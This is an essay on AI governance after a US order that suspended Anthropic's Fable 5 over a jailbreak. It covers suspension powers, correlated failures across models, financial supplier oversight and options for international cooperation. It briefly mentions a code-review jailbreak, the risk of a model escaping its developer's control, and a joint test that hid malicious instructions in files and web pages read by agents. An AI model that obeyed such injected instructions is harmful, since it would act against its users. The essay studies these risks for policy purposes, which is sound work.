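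The June order was written as a limit on a user group and would have let American citizens keep both models. Anthropic had no way to apply that limit in time, so the order stopped both models completely. Commerce then eased the restrictions. On 26 June it allowed access for a smaller user group that Anthropic could check, and on 30 June it resolved the case by accepting a tighter filter, the mildest measure in the table.

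The precise filter probably took longer than a weekend to build, but Anthropic might have had a crude one ready much sooner. The jailbreak worked by asking Fable 5 to read code and fix its flaws, so Anthropic could have sent every code review request to the older Opus 4.8 until it had something better. That would have inconvenienced programmers but not other users. Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix the problem. Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence by the evening of the order, though Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order. A rule requiring the government to hand over its evidence, and the developer to respond within a day or two, would at least show which side was causing the delay.

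As a rough calculation, suppose 10 million people use a model every day. Suspending it for 19 days would remove 190 million days of use. A crude filter that wrongly diverted 5% of those people to an older model over the same period would affect 9.5 million days of use, and they would still get answers. The suspension would cause at least twenty times the disruption, so a government that chooses it should expect it to prevent much more harm than the filter would. This could be true for a jailbreak that lets anyone attack a power grid, but it is hard to believe for one whose known results a much weaker model could reproduce.

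To make such judgements less improvised, Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily others could find the technique. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion by Anthropic's tests. The government's fear makes most sense if it is about the range of attacks, since a trick that works for one flaw may work for many. A regulator could use these four criteria, but it should set the scores that trigger a suspension itself, because the companies writing the scale are among those it would suspend.

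Regulators should give a measure's duration as much weight as its severity. They can reasonably stop a model for 48 hours on one credible report, because the danger might be real and a mistaken stop that short does fairly little harm. Each further week should require better evidence. The June order instead put the burden on Anthropic, which had to satisfy the government while the restriction stayed in place for two weeks.

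### Powers to halt a model

Before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessment found unacceptably dangerous. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the suspension, the company drafted a bill along these lines, which Baker Botts summarises. The government could halt the release or use of a model only if three conditions were met:

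- the model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk
- the risk is of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- the danger comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model escaping its developer's control

The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

| Power | Who decides | What they must show | Check on the decision |
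|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | BIS | No published standard for AI models | None beforehand, and limited review in court |
| EU AI Act, interim measures | The European Commission | A risk of serious damage and an initial finding that the company broke the Act | Challenge in the EU's courts |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The Commerce Secretary | An emergency | A quick hearing, then federal courts |
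| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | A near-term risk above the thresholds, from one of the three causes | The judge decides first |

Under Anthropic's bill, the June suspension would probably have failed. Commerce would have had to explain to a judge how the jailbreak could lead to $1 billion in damage, and Anthropic would have answered that weaker models could write the same code. If officials had stronger, unpublished evidence, they could have shown it to the judge in private. Either way, a judge would have reviewed the facts before millions of people lost the model.

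Anthropic's thresholds are high, and the company has an obvious interest in keeping them high. Because the test concerns future risk, it could still be met even though, according to Baker Botts, no incident disclosed by leading developers has yet caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The bigger problem is that the test covers only certain causes of harm. If agents tricked users around the world out of $1.2 billion, the damage would be large enough, but ordinary fraud is neither a biological weapon nor a cyberattack, and the developer might still be in full control of its model. Sexualised images like Grok's wouldn't qualify either. Such harms seldom justify stopping a whole model, but a court should be able to order a milder measure, such as disabling image editing or an agent's access to payments. A bill that included the full range of measures could set a lower threshold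 for each milder one.

A judge can act quickly enough to stop a dangerous model. American courts already issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes before the other side has had a chance to reply. An order issued without notice expires after 14 days at most, unless the judge extends it for good reason or the other side consents. Under such a rule, Commerce could still have stopped Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June, but by 26 June it would have had to persuade a judge that the danger remained. On that day, Commerce actually let Mythos 5, the more dangerous product, go back to its chosen users and kept Fable 5 switched off for everyone else.

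## Limiting the harm when many depend on one model

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on 12 June, every product built on it lost the model at about the same time. If those products had been spread across ten unrelated models, they could have failed just as often on average, but mostly on different days.

Suppose n organisations each fail on a given day with probability p. The expected number of failures is np, however the failures are related. The *variance*, which measures how far the number swings around that average, depends on the *correlation* r between any two organisations' failures. A correlation of 0 means the failures are unrelated, and 1 means the organisations always fail together. The variance is

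np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

If n organisations each fail with probability p, and their failures are independent, the number of failures has variance np(1 − p). Any additional variance comes from the links between organisations, since each has n − 1 others that may fail with it.

If each of ten organisations has a 1% chance of failure, the expected number that fail is 0.1 in every row of the table below. The variance alone doesn't determine how often all ten fail together, so the table assumes that all ten depend on one common component on a share r of days, and that each depends on its own component on the other days.

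| Correlation | Variance | At least one fails | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.099 | 9.6% of days | 1 day in 10^20 |
| 0.1 | 0.188 | 8.7% of days | 1 day in 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.545 | 5.3% of days | 1 day in 200 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1% of days | 1 day in 100 |

Sharing a model makes days without incidents more common, so a regulator who counted only the days with incidents would see an improvement. But with a correlation of just 0.1 between failures, a total failure, which would otherwise almost never happen, happens about once every three years.

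The harm from operators failing together depends on the service. If one payments operator fails, shops can often take payments through another, but if all of them fail at once, many people can't pay at all.

### Harm without an outage

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers *algorithmic monoculture*, after fields planted with a single crop. It can do harm even when the algorithm works normally. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each hiring the highest-ranked candidate still available.

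If both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire gets the runner-up on a list that may be wrong. If it ranked the candidates itself, it would assess them independently. Under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some algorithm accurate enough that each firm would choose it over its own judgement, but that leaves them with worse hires overall than if neither had used it. This happens only at some levels of accuracy, because a nearly perfect algorithm would give the firms the two best candidates.

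The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) works out a limit on the loss for one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

Several systems can each be accurate for most people and still all fail the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this by dividing the number of people whom every system gets wrong by the number expected if the systems' errors were unrelated. For example, if three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants and their errors are unrelated, all three would wrongly refuse one applicant in 1,000. If the actual figure is five in 1,000, the measure is 5.

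In one study, researchers trained simple prediction programs on German credit records and American census data. Some programs learned from the same records and others from separate samples of the same data. Sharing records generally led the programs to fail the same people more often, although the error rates were nearly identical. A regulator who checked only each lender's accuracy would have missed this. Comparing racial groups would also have revealed little, because the effect was mostly on individuals.

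Experiments on shared models gave mixed results. Programs adapted from one image model were less likely to fail the same people than programs trained from scratch. In the language tests, failures were most concentrated on the same groups when developers left the shared model's weights unchanged, as deployers of a hosted model usually do. But these experiments used much smaller models than Fable 5, so they are weak evidence about it.

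### Different suppliers, similar mistakes

Using several models instead of one limits the harm only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so chance alone would produce a match a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance.

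More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although neither company had announced a connection. A bank that buys from two suppliers to reduce its risk could therefore be getting nearly the same model from both.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, with 20 language models scoring résumés and each firm interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. All the firms were advertising the same job, so some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for every firm.

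*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher figures for forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Part of that correlation comes from the measure itself, which subtracts the same outcome from every model's forecast, so two forecasters who answered "50%" to everything would have a correlation of 1. Some answers may also have been in the models' training data. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that whether models agree "too much" depends on which models and questions are chosen, and on how independent models would be expected to behave.

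Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, addressed part of this problem by estimating chance agreement from the other models in their sample. They had 38 models write answers to open-ended prompts, then compressed each pair of models' answers together. The combined file shrinks more when two models write in similar patterns. They then gave the models ten other tests.

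Agreement on wrong answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, so even the most different pairs agreed more than chance would predict. More similar pairs tended to agree more on all ten tests, but the relationship was fairly weak and statistically clear on only four. Comparing the meaning of the models' answers without the compression measure did not help find pairs with different errors.

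A deployer choosing a backup can test it directly by running a few thousand of its own past cases through both the main model and the backup, and counting how often they make the same mistake. Regulators should ask for that count as well as the names of the two suppliers.

### When one model is still the better choice

Suppose ten organisations can share a model that fails on 1% of days or use ten separate models that each fail on 2%. Sharing halves the expected number of failures, from 0.2 a day to 0.1. If each failure does damage D, and a day when all ten fail does extra damage E, the expected daily damage is 0.1D + 0.01E with the shared model and about 0.2D with separate models. The shared model is therefore better unless ten simultaneous failures do more than twice the damage of ten separate ones (E > 10D). That is unlikely for ten insurers drafting letters but could easily be true for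 ten payments operators.

In the hiring simulation, firms did best when each used one of the newest and most accurate models, even though those models' errors were correlated. Among the arrangements with language models, firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen one. Hired applicants got jobs they liked better under a single model, because the favourites received several offers and could choose. But *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), citing Peng and Garg's theoretical work, notes that monoculture especially increases uncertainty for high-risk applicants.

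### Recent outages

Many large outages have started in the cloud services that AI models run on. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* mentions a Google Cloud outage in October 2026 that affected several European firms for hours, and a 24-hour Microsoft outage in November. A year earlier, a fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region disrupted services around the world for about 15 hours, and the outage-reporting website Downdetector received more than 17 million reports. AWS later offered Fable 5 from the same region.

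Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites the October 2025 cloud outage as evidence that British finance depends heavily on a few suppliers. Walker (2026) reports in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* that outside suppliers cause about a third of technology failures at EU financial firms.

AI companies can also cause their own outages. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed new monitoring software that overloaded the systems controlling its servers. ChatGPT and the company's services for businesses were down or badly impaired for more than four hours. A register of model versions would not have recorded this change, because the models stayed the same.

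The work lost during an outage is a better measure of harm than complaints or hours of downtime. Ten minutes without payments on the Saturday before Christmas could do more harm than four hours without an insurer's chatbot. The study of Italy's ChatGPT block measured lost work. Financial regulators could collect similar evidence by requiring firms to report how many payments failed and how long it took to switch to a substitute.

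### How financial regulators supervise suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. The EU's three financial authorities used this data to identify the most important suppliers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The law sets four criteria for identifying them: how much a supplier's failure would disrupt finance, how important the affected firms are, whether those firms use the supplier for critical work, and how hard the supplier would be to replace.

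In November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities designated 19 technology suppliers as critical, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM. Each supplier has a lead overseer, which can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the supervisory staff at about 30, fewer than two for each supplier.

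The overseer can't force a supplier to follow its recommendations, but it can impose daily penalties on a supplier that withholds information or refuses an inspection. These can be up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with €40 billion in annual turnover, that is about €1.1 million a day and €200 million in all. As a last resort, national authorities can make financial firms stop using the supplier. Making them stop using a large cloud company could cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent.

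Much of the practical protection comes from duties on the financial firms themselves. They must make and test plans for leaving suppliers that support critical work. Larger firms selected by their authorities must also undergo a simulated cyberattack at least every three years.

Britain's *critical third parties* regime is similar. The Treasury designates suppliers, generally on the recommendation of the Bank of England and two other financial regulators, and the three regulators then supervise those suppliers together. The Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in July 2026. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

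According to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, these suppliers may have to test how they would cope with specific disasters, assess themselves, and report incidents in stages to both regulators and customers. Regulators can also require a review by an outside expert. But oversight covers only the resilience of the services they provide to British finance. The FCA stresses in *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) that designation is not a licence and that financial firms remain responsible for their own backup plans.

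Neither list includes a company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft develop models too, but the British list names their cloud businesses, and supervision doesn't automatically cover a model sold through a designated cloud. This will probably change. In January, a parliamentary committee asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) reports that, after the July designations, the committee said specific AI firms might need to follow. In the EU, DORA's joint oversight director, Marc Andries, told Reuters in December that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future, though he gave no date.

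Designating Anthropic would not have kept Fable 5 running in June. European supervisors could have asked how the company planned to warn banks, but they can't overrule an American order. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that even their control over American cloud companies may be limited. British and EU regulators agreed in January 2026 to coordinate their oversight (Insurance Journal, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU*, 2026), which should help with shared suppliers but gives them no power over the US government. The exit plans matter more in such a case because banks can carry them out without American permission.

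### A payments operator loses its model overnight

The June letter reached Anthropic at 11:21 on a Friday night, Stockholm time. Suppose a Swedish payments operator had relied on Fable 5 to check for fraud. The operator and its figures are invented. It handles two million payments a day, and its ordinary software flags 20,000 as suspicious. The model clears 95% of those, and people check the other 1,000. At five minutes a case and seven working hours a day, this takes 12 people, whose time costs €50 an hour.

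The operator's software should never wait for the model. If no answer comes within a few seconds, fixed rules should let small payments through and hold large ones. The quickest substitute would then be an older model from the same developer, since Anthropic's other models kept running in June. That wouldn't help if the whole company were unavailable, so the operator needs other options:

| Fallback | Yearly cost of keeping it ready | Extra staff while in use | Extra cost over 19 days |
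|---|---|---|---|
| A second supplier's model, which clears 90% | €107,000 | 12 | €79,000 |
| A downloaded model, which clears 85% | €600,000 | 24 | €158,000 |
| People check all flagged payments | Mostly training | 226 | €1.5 million |
| People check only the 2,000 largest | Mostly training | 12 | €1.1 million, mostly fraud |

The 19 days are how long Fable 5 was unavailable to the public. The second supplier's yearly cost includes €100,000 for engineers and tests, and about €7,000 to send it 5% of the cases every day to check whether it still works. The downloaded model needs two rented servers at €20 an hour each and €250,000 for staff. The last row assumes that 1% of the unchecked payments are fraudulent and that each fraudulent payment costs the operator €300.

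If an outage this long happens once in ten years, the second supplier costs about €115,000 a year on average, and checking everything by hand costs about €150,000. The difference is fairly small, but no operator could find 226 trained people on a Saturday morning. Manual checking is therefore realistic only for the largest payments, or for the hours before another model takes over.

The second model should run on a different cloud. Form3, one of the payments companies Britain designated, already runs its service on several clouds at once so that payments continue when one fails, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. But two American models on two American clouds would still be exposed to an order that covered both developers.

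A downloaded model would keep working after such an order if it ran on machines outside American control. Keeping one would cost about €616,000 a year on average, which is hard to justify for this operator alone. The operator could store the weights and rent servers only for tests and emergencies, but it would have to reserve the servers in advance because thousands of other firms would need them at the same time. Ten operators could share one installation for about €60,000 each, but they would again share a single point of failure.

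When the original model returns, the operator should test it on a small share of cases before switching back. Fable 5, for example, came back with a stricter filter, so it was not quite the service its customers had tested.

### National and downloadable substitutes

After the June order, Indian lawyers and executives called for a similar fallback for the whole country. Thomas J Vallianeth, a lawyer quoted by Business Standard, recommended buying models from more regions, using smaller models, and running downloadable ones on Indian machines. He also wanted contracts to allow for political disruption. Ashish Tandon, who runs the security company Indusface, said critical sectors should never depend on "borrowed technology with no indigenous fallback". *Anthropic blackout episode shows that frontier AI needs global governance*, in The Indian Express, argued instead for international rules that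 India would help write.

None of the people Business Standard quotes estimate what independence would cost. In March 2024, the Indian government approved about $1.25 billion over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, or $250 million a year. That had to cover computing, data, training and support for startups as well as models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed law for leading developers would apply only to companies that spend four times as much each year on AI research and development. India could train useful models with this money, especially for its own languages, but it couldn't expect to match the best American ones.

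Europe has planned more spending, much of it on computing hardware. In February 2025, well before the June order, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for large AI computing centres. In *AI is no longer borderless*, Rusic describes European efforts to rely less on American providers and argues that downloadable models have narrowed the performance gap enough to make switching practical for many business tasks. He runs a company that sells tools for building AI systems, so he has a financial interest in this view.

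Some independent evidence supports it, though. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best downloadable models were about three months behind the best models overall. That lag matters little to an insurer whose older model already meets its needs, but it could matter a great deal to a security team facing attackers with the newest tools. Many of the strongest downloadable models were Chinese, so the estimate doesn't apply to models trained in India or Europe. China's proposed export controls could make future versions harder to get, although copies already on Indian servers would continue to work.

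Price is a bigger obstacle for small users. The invented payments operator would pay about 8 cents a case to run its own downloaded model all year, compared with 2 cents for a hosted one, because it would need its own engineers and servers that stand idle at night. A national service could spread those costs over hundreds of banks and hospitals. But if they all moved their daily work to one national model, they would share its errors and outages, and their own government could switch it off.

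For most countries, a tested backup is therefore a better first purchase than a rival to Fable 5. A government could keep copies of several downloadable models, reserve enough domestic computing capacity to run them for hospitals, payments and emergency services, and test them in the languages those services use. The services would normally use the best hosted models and practise switching to the backup at least once a year.

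## Dividing the work among countries

A tested backup helps a country cope with a decision made abroad, but it gives the country no say in that decision. The home country can give the developer orders, while user countries bear much of the harm when a hosted model fails or becomes unavailable. One service may also be unable to comply with every country's laws. For example, one country may require a developer to keep users' requests for six months so that police can investigate fraud, while another requires it to delete them after 30 days.

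Suppose 30 countries must each approve a model before a single worldwide version can go on sale, and each independently approves with probability 0.95. The chance that all of them approve is 0.95^30, or about 21%, even though each regulator is lenient. For a 50% chance that all 30 approve, each country would have to approve about 97.7% of the time. The same calculation applies to delays. If each country has a 90% chance of finishing its review within 30 days, all 30 finish on time in about 4% of cases.

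Real regulators read each other's findings, and a serious fault would worry most of them at once. Their decisions therefore aren't independent, and the chance of unanimous approval is probably higher than 21%. It would still be too low for any developer to count on when planning a launch.

### Three ways out

The developer can offer separate versions, so that one country's refusal doesn't affect the others. On average, 28.5 of the 30 countries would then get the model. Separate versions work well when countries want different filters or tools, but badly when a country wants a dangerous skill trained out of the weights.

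Another possibility is to apply the *strictest rule* to everyone. That makes sense for help with biological weapons, which nearly every government wants to block, but much less sense for speech. Thailand imprisons people for insulting its king, and a developer that applied Thai law worldwide would stop a Swedish student from using the model to write a satire about him. If 30 countries each banned a different 1% of requests, users everywhere would lose 30% of them.

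Countries can also *share the decision*. If approval by 20 out of 30 countries were enough, the model in the example would fail to win approval only about once in ten million attempts. But the failure rate is this low because the vote overrules the one or two countries that typically object, and those countries will care a lot about what they can still do at home.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, expect a mix of fragmented regulation and occasional bursts of cooperation, because too much is at stake for countries to let others write their rules. If they are right, an arrangement for dividing the work has to be useful even when some countries join only part of it.

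### Who tests, decides and objects

| Arrangement | Who tests | Who decides | Who is informed | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | The home country | The home country, and each user country for its own market | Countries in the agreement | Any of them, by withdrawing recognition at home |
| Certified countries | National regulators | National regulators on models, an international body on countries | All members | Members, through the body's board |
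| Lead supervisor with a college | The lead, with help from the others | The lead | The college | College members, without a veto |
| Lead authority with dispute settlement | The lead | The lead, or a joint board if there is a dispute | Every authority concerned | Any of those authorities, within a deadline |
| International agency | The agency | A board of governments | All members | Members, through the board |

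### Accepting another country's approval

If Sweden recognised American approvals, Swedish officials would receive the American test file, check that it covered the right version of the model, and allow its use in Sweden without repeating the tests. They could withdraw recognition later, but that would affect only Sweden.

Such agreements can take a long time to start working. In 1998 the United States and the EU agreed to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, but they never fully put the agreement into practice. They replaced its terms in 2017, and the US Food and Drug Administration announced in July 2019 that it had finished checking the EU countries' inspectorates.

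Recognition can also spread one country's mistake. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, and foreign authorities relied heavily on its work. Two crashes then killed 346 people. In October 2019 an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported that the FAA had known too little about the flight-control software involved in the crashes to assess it independently. But those authorities had kept the right to act alone, and China grounded the plane on 11 March 2019 and the EU on 12 March, before the FAA did on 13 March.

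Aviation authorities broadly agree on what a safe aircraft must be able to do, but AI regulators have no such agreement about models. Schwab and colleagues found that most of the testing rules in their survey name a kind of test without saying what counts as passing, and 90 of the 136 allow self-assessment. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the American tests of hacking ability are voluntary. Sweden therefore has no binding American approval to recognise, but it could accept American test results and apply its own standard to them. That would save much of the work and leave the decision in Sweden.

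### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries and leaving national regulators to oversee models and companies. An International AI Organisation would set minimum standards and check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. Each national regulator would license developers, large data centres and models above a computing threshold. The paper gives 10^24 operations as an example, a tenth of the EU's threshold.

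Member countries would refuse products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips or models. Punishing a rule-breaker usually takes political effort, so governments tend to leave it to each other. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a government would have to make an effort to avoid enforcing the rules. They acknowledge that this version is harder to launch and could collapse if an important market left.

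The idea is modeled on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that audits how well countries oversee aviation. Other countries decide how to respond to a bad result. In May 2021, the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's oversight fell short of ICAO standards, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until September 2023.

Another example is the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. According to Trager and colleagues, 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They add that its effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure. The Task Force's own 2022 review found that countries were much better at passing laws than at making them work.

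Certification suits aircraft because a country can refuse to let an uncertified airliner land. A hosted model's answer arrives as text, and a customs officer can't tell whether an uncertified model helped design an imported pump. The threat of a ban is also hard to believe if the United States doesn't join the scheme, because members would have to stop buying from OpenAI and Anthropic, which would immediately hurt their own banks and hospitals.

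### A lead supervisor and a college

In a *college*, one supervisor leads and the others get information, ask questions and give advice. The best precedent for a hosted AI model may be Swift, a Belgian cooperative whose network carries payment instructions between banks in most countries. The National Bank of Belgium leads the oversight of Swift, working with the central banks of large economies. Since 2012, a wider forum has also kept other central banks informed, including those of China, India and South Africa. The overseers rely mainly on persuasion, according to the Belgian bank's published descriptions.

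After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly ordered Swift to hand over payment records from its American data centre. The central banks overseeing Swift learned of this in 2002 but considered it outside their task and kept it confidential, as the European Data Protection Supervisor described in a 2007 opinion on the European Central Bank's role. The public found out from newspapers in 2006. Swift later kept European traffic in Europe, and a 2010 agreement between the EU and the United States set conditions for American access.

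In February 2016, thieves broke into the Bangladeshi central bank's computers and used Swift messages to steal $81 million, without needing to break into Swift's central systems. Swift introduced mandatory security rules for its customers only after the theft. An AI college that watched only the developer could similarly miss a deployer with badly protected accounts.

International banks have supervisory colleges too. Belgian and Dutch supervisors had cooperated for years on Fortis, a bank active in both countries, when it ran into trouble in 2008. The two countries' supervisors then judged the situation differently from each other, and the rescue split the bank along national lines, according to a 2010 report by the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banking supervision.

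The lead supervisor's interests would differ from those in the Swift arrangement. Belgium, which leads the oversight of Swift, has little to gain from restricting it. The United States would lead a college of supervisors for Anthropic or OpenAI, and it treats their models as strategic assets.

### A lead authority that others can overrule

EU data protection law puts one national authority in the lead but lets the others overrule it. The lead authority, from the country where the company has its main European office, investigates and sends the others a draft decision. They have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, which consists of the national authorities and the EU's own data protection supervisor. The Board decides by a two-thirds vote, normally within one or two months.

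The Board's published decisions show that objections can change a case a great deal. Ireland's authority proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million over how it informed users. After other authorities objected, the Board made Ireland reconsider, and the final fine in September 2021 was €225 million. In a case about Facebook data sent to the United States, Ireland proposed no fine. Four authorities objected, and in May 2023 Ireland fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion.

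Each case took about two years and nine months from the start of the inquiry. The EU has since adopted deadlines for such inquiries, generally 12 to 15 months before extensions. That is still slow for a hosted model. Fable 5, for example, had two successors within six months of its release.

The process also applies only to companies with an office in the EU. OpenAI had none when Italy acted against ChatGPT in 2023, so the Italian authority could move quickly on its own. After OpenAI set up an Irish office in February 2024, the Irish authority became the lead regulator.

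The authorities in this system apply one law, and the EU's Court of Justice can overrule all of them. No court has that power over both US and Swedish regulators, so a vote against the home country would not be binding.

### An international agency

An international agency could employ its own testers, examine a model on the developer's premises and report to a board of governments. People often compare such an agency to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting material to make them. The IAEA's board can refer a breach to the UN Security Council. Some seats on the board are reserved for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest a similar rule to keep the leading AI countries involved.

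The IAEA missed a secret Iraqi programme that came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, and later gained wider inspection powers. It did better with North Korea, which its board found in breach in 1993 and reported to the Security Council. But governments were still unable to stop North Korea from announcing its withdrawal from the nuclear treaty in 2003 and testing a weapon in 2006.

Inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains, but a thief can copy a model's weights without removing anything. A more serious difference is that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency with the same rules would inspect every country except the United States and China, which have most of the models worth inspecting.

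Those two countries would also worry that a rival's inspectors might learn how their companies train models. Trager and colleagues would therefore leave inspections of leading developers to national regulators. Their international body could adopt a standard without learning the full technical reason for it, which protects secrets but requires a lot of trust.

### What exists in December 2026

None of the five arrangements exists worldwide for general-purpose AI models. So far, governments have mostly held meetings, developed shared methods and made promises.

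| Body or agreement | What it does | Binding duties |
|---|---|---|
| Network of government AI institutes | Joint tests and advice on testing | None |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | Yearly meetings and reports | None |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | A code of conduct for developers, with voluntary company reports | None |
| US–China dialogue | Talks, and an agreed channel for incidents | No published duty on developers |
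| Council of Europe AI convention | Rules on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | For countries that ratify it, with an exemption for national security |
| EU AI Act | Rules for models on the EU market | For providers, wherever they are based |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest thing to a shared testing service. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025 and has the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members had just completed their first guide for outside evaluators when they met in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice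 and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide, which covers choosing tests, making results comparable and keeping logs.

Its members have run three joint tests. According to Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, the first tested Llama 3.1 405B and the second tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Nine members took part in the third, but the United States did not. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one part of the third test, in which testers gave two AI agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly fraudulent, and others hid malicious instructions in a file or web page that the agent had to read.

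On average, one agent passed about 46% of the tasks and the other about 23%. The agents were less dangerous than these figures suggest, because refusing a harmless task or doing it badly also counted as a failure. Each agent tried each task only once per language. Two other AI models also judged the results, and they disagreed with the human judges in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and language. They generally disagreed most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

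Seah and colleagues mainly wanted to improve testing methods and didn't name the agents' models, so no government could use their results to approve a product. But the exercise shows what countries can add by pooling their work. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, and members supplied fluent speakers of languages that an American licensing test might leave out.

The network can't issue an order based on a bad test result, and few of the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues surveyed can. Its members also aren't neutral. The American institute will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to NIST (2026), its parent agency. This is normal for a national body but gives other countries a reason to repeat some of its tests.

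The UN reaches far more countries. Representatives of 170 countries attended its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, according to *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026). The president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, urged governments not to wait for all 193 members to agree. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that she called such agreement "almost impossible" at a related summit. That week the UN also launched a commission of political leaders and company executives to widen access to AI, but the commission has no regulatory role.

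American and Chinese officials describe their dialogue in nearly the same words. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, and the main difference is that the Americans write "super intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI". Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the governments planned to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. Comparable tests would be a useful first step towards each country recognising the other's results.

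After the meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A future president of either country could easily deny or reinterpret the agreement. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which makes a binding agreement unlikely while he is in office.

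### The June order under each arrangement

The United States based its June 2026 order on national security, which governments usually exempt from international agreements. Trager and colleagues point out that world trade law lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security. None of the five arrangements would have restrained the order unless the United States had agreed in advance that they would cover national security cases.

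If it had agreed, Sweden could have kept approving Fable 5 under mutual recognition, but it couldn't have made Anthropic run the model. British or Japanese test results might still have given Washington a second opinion on the jailbreak.

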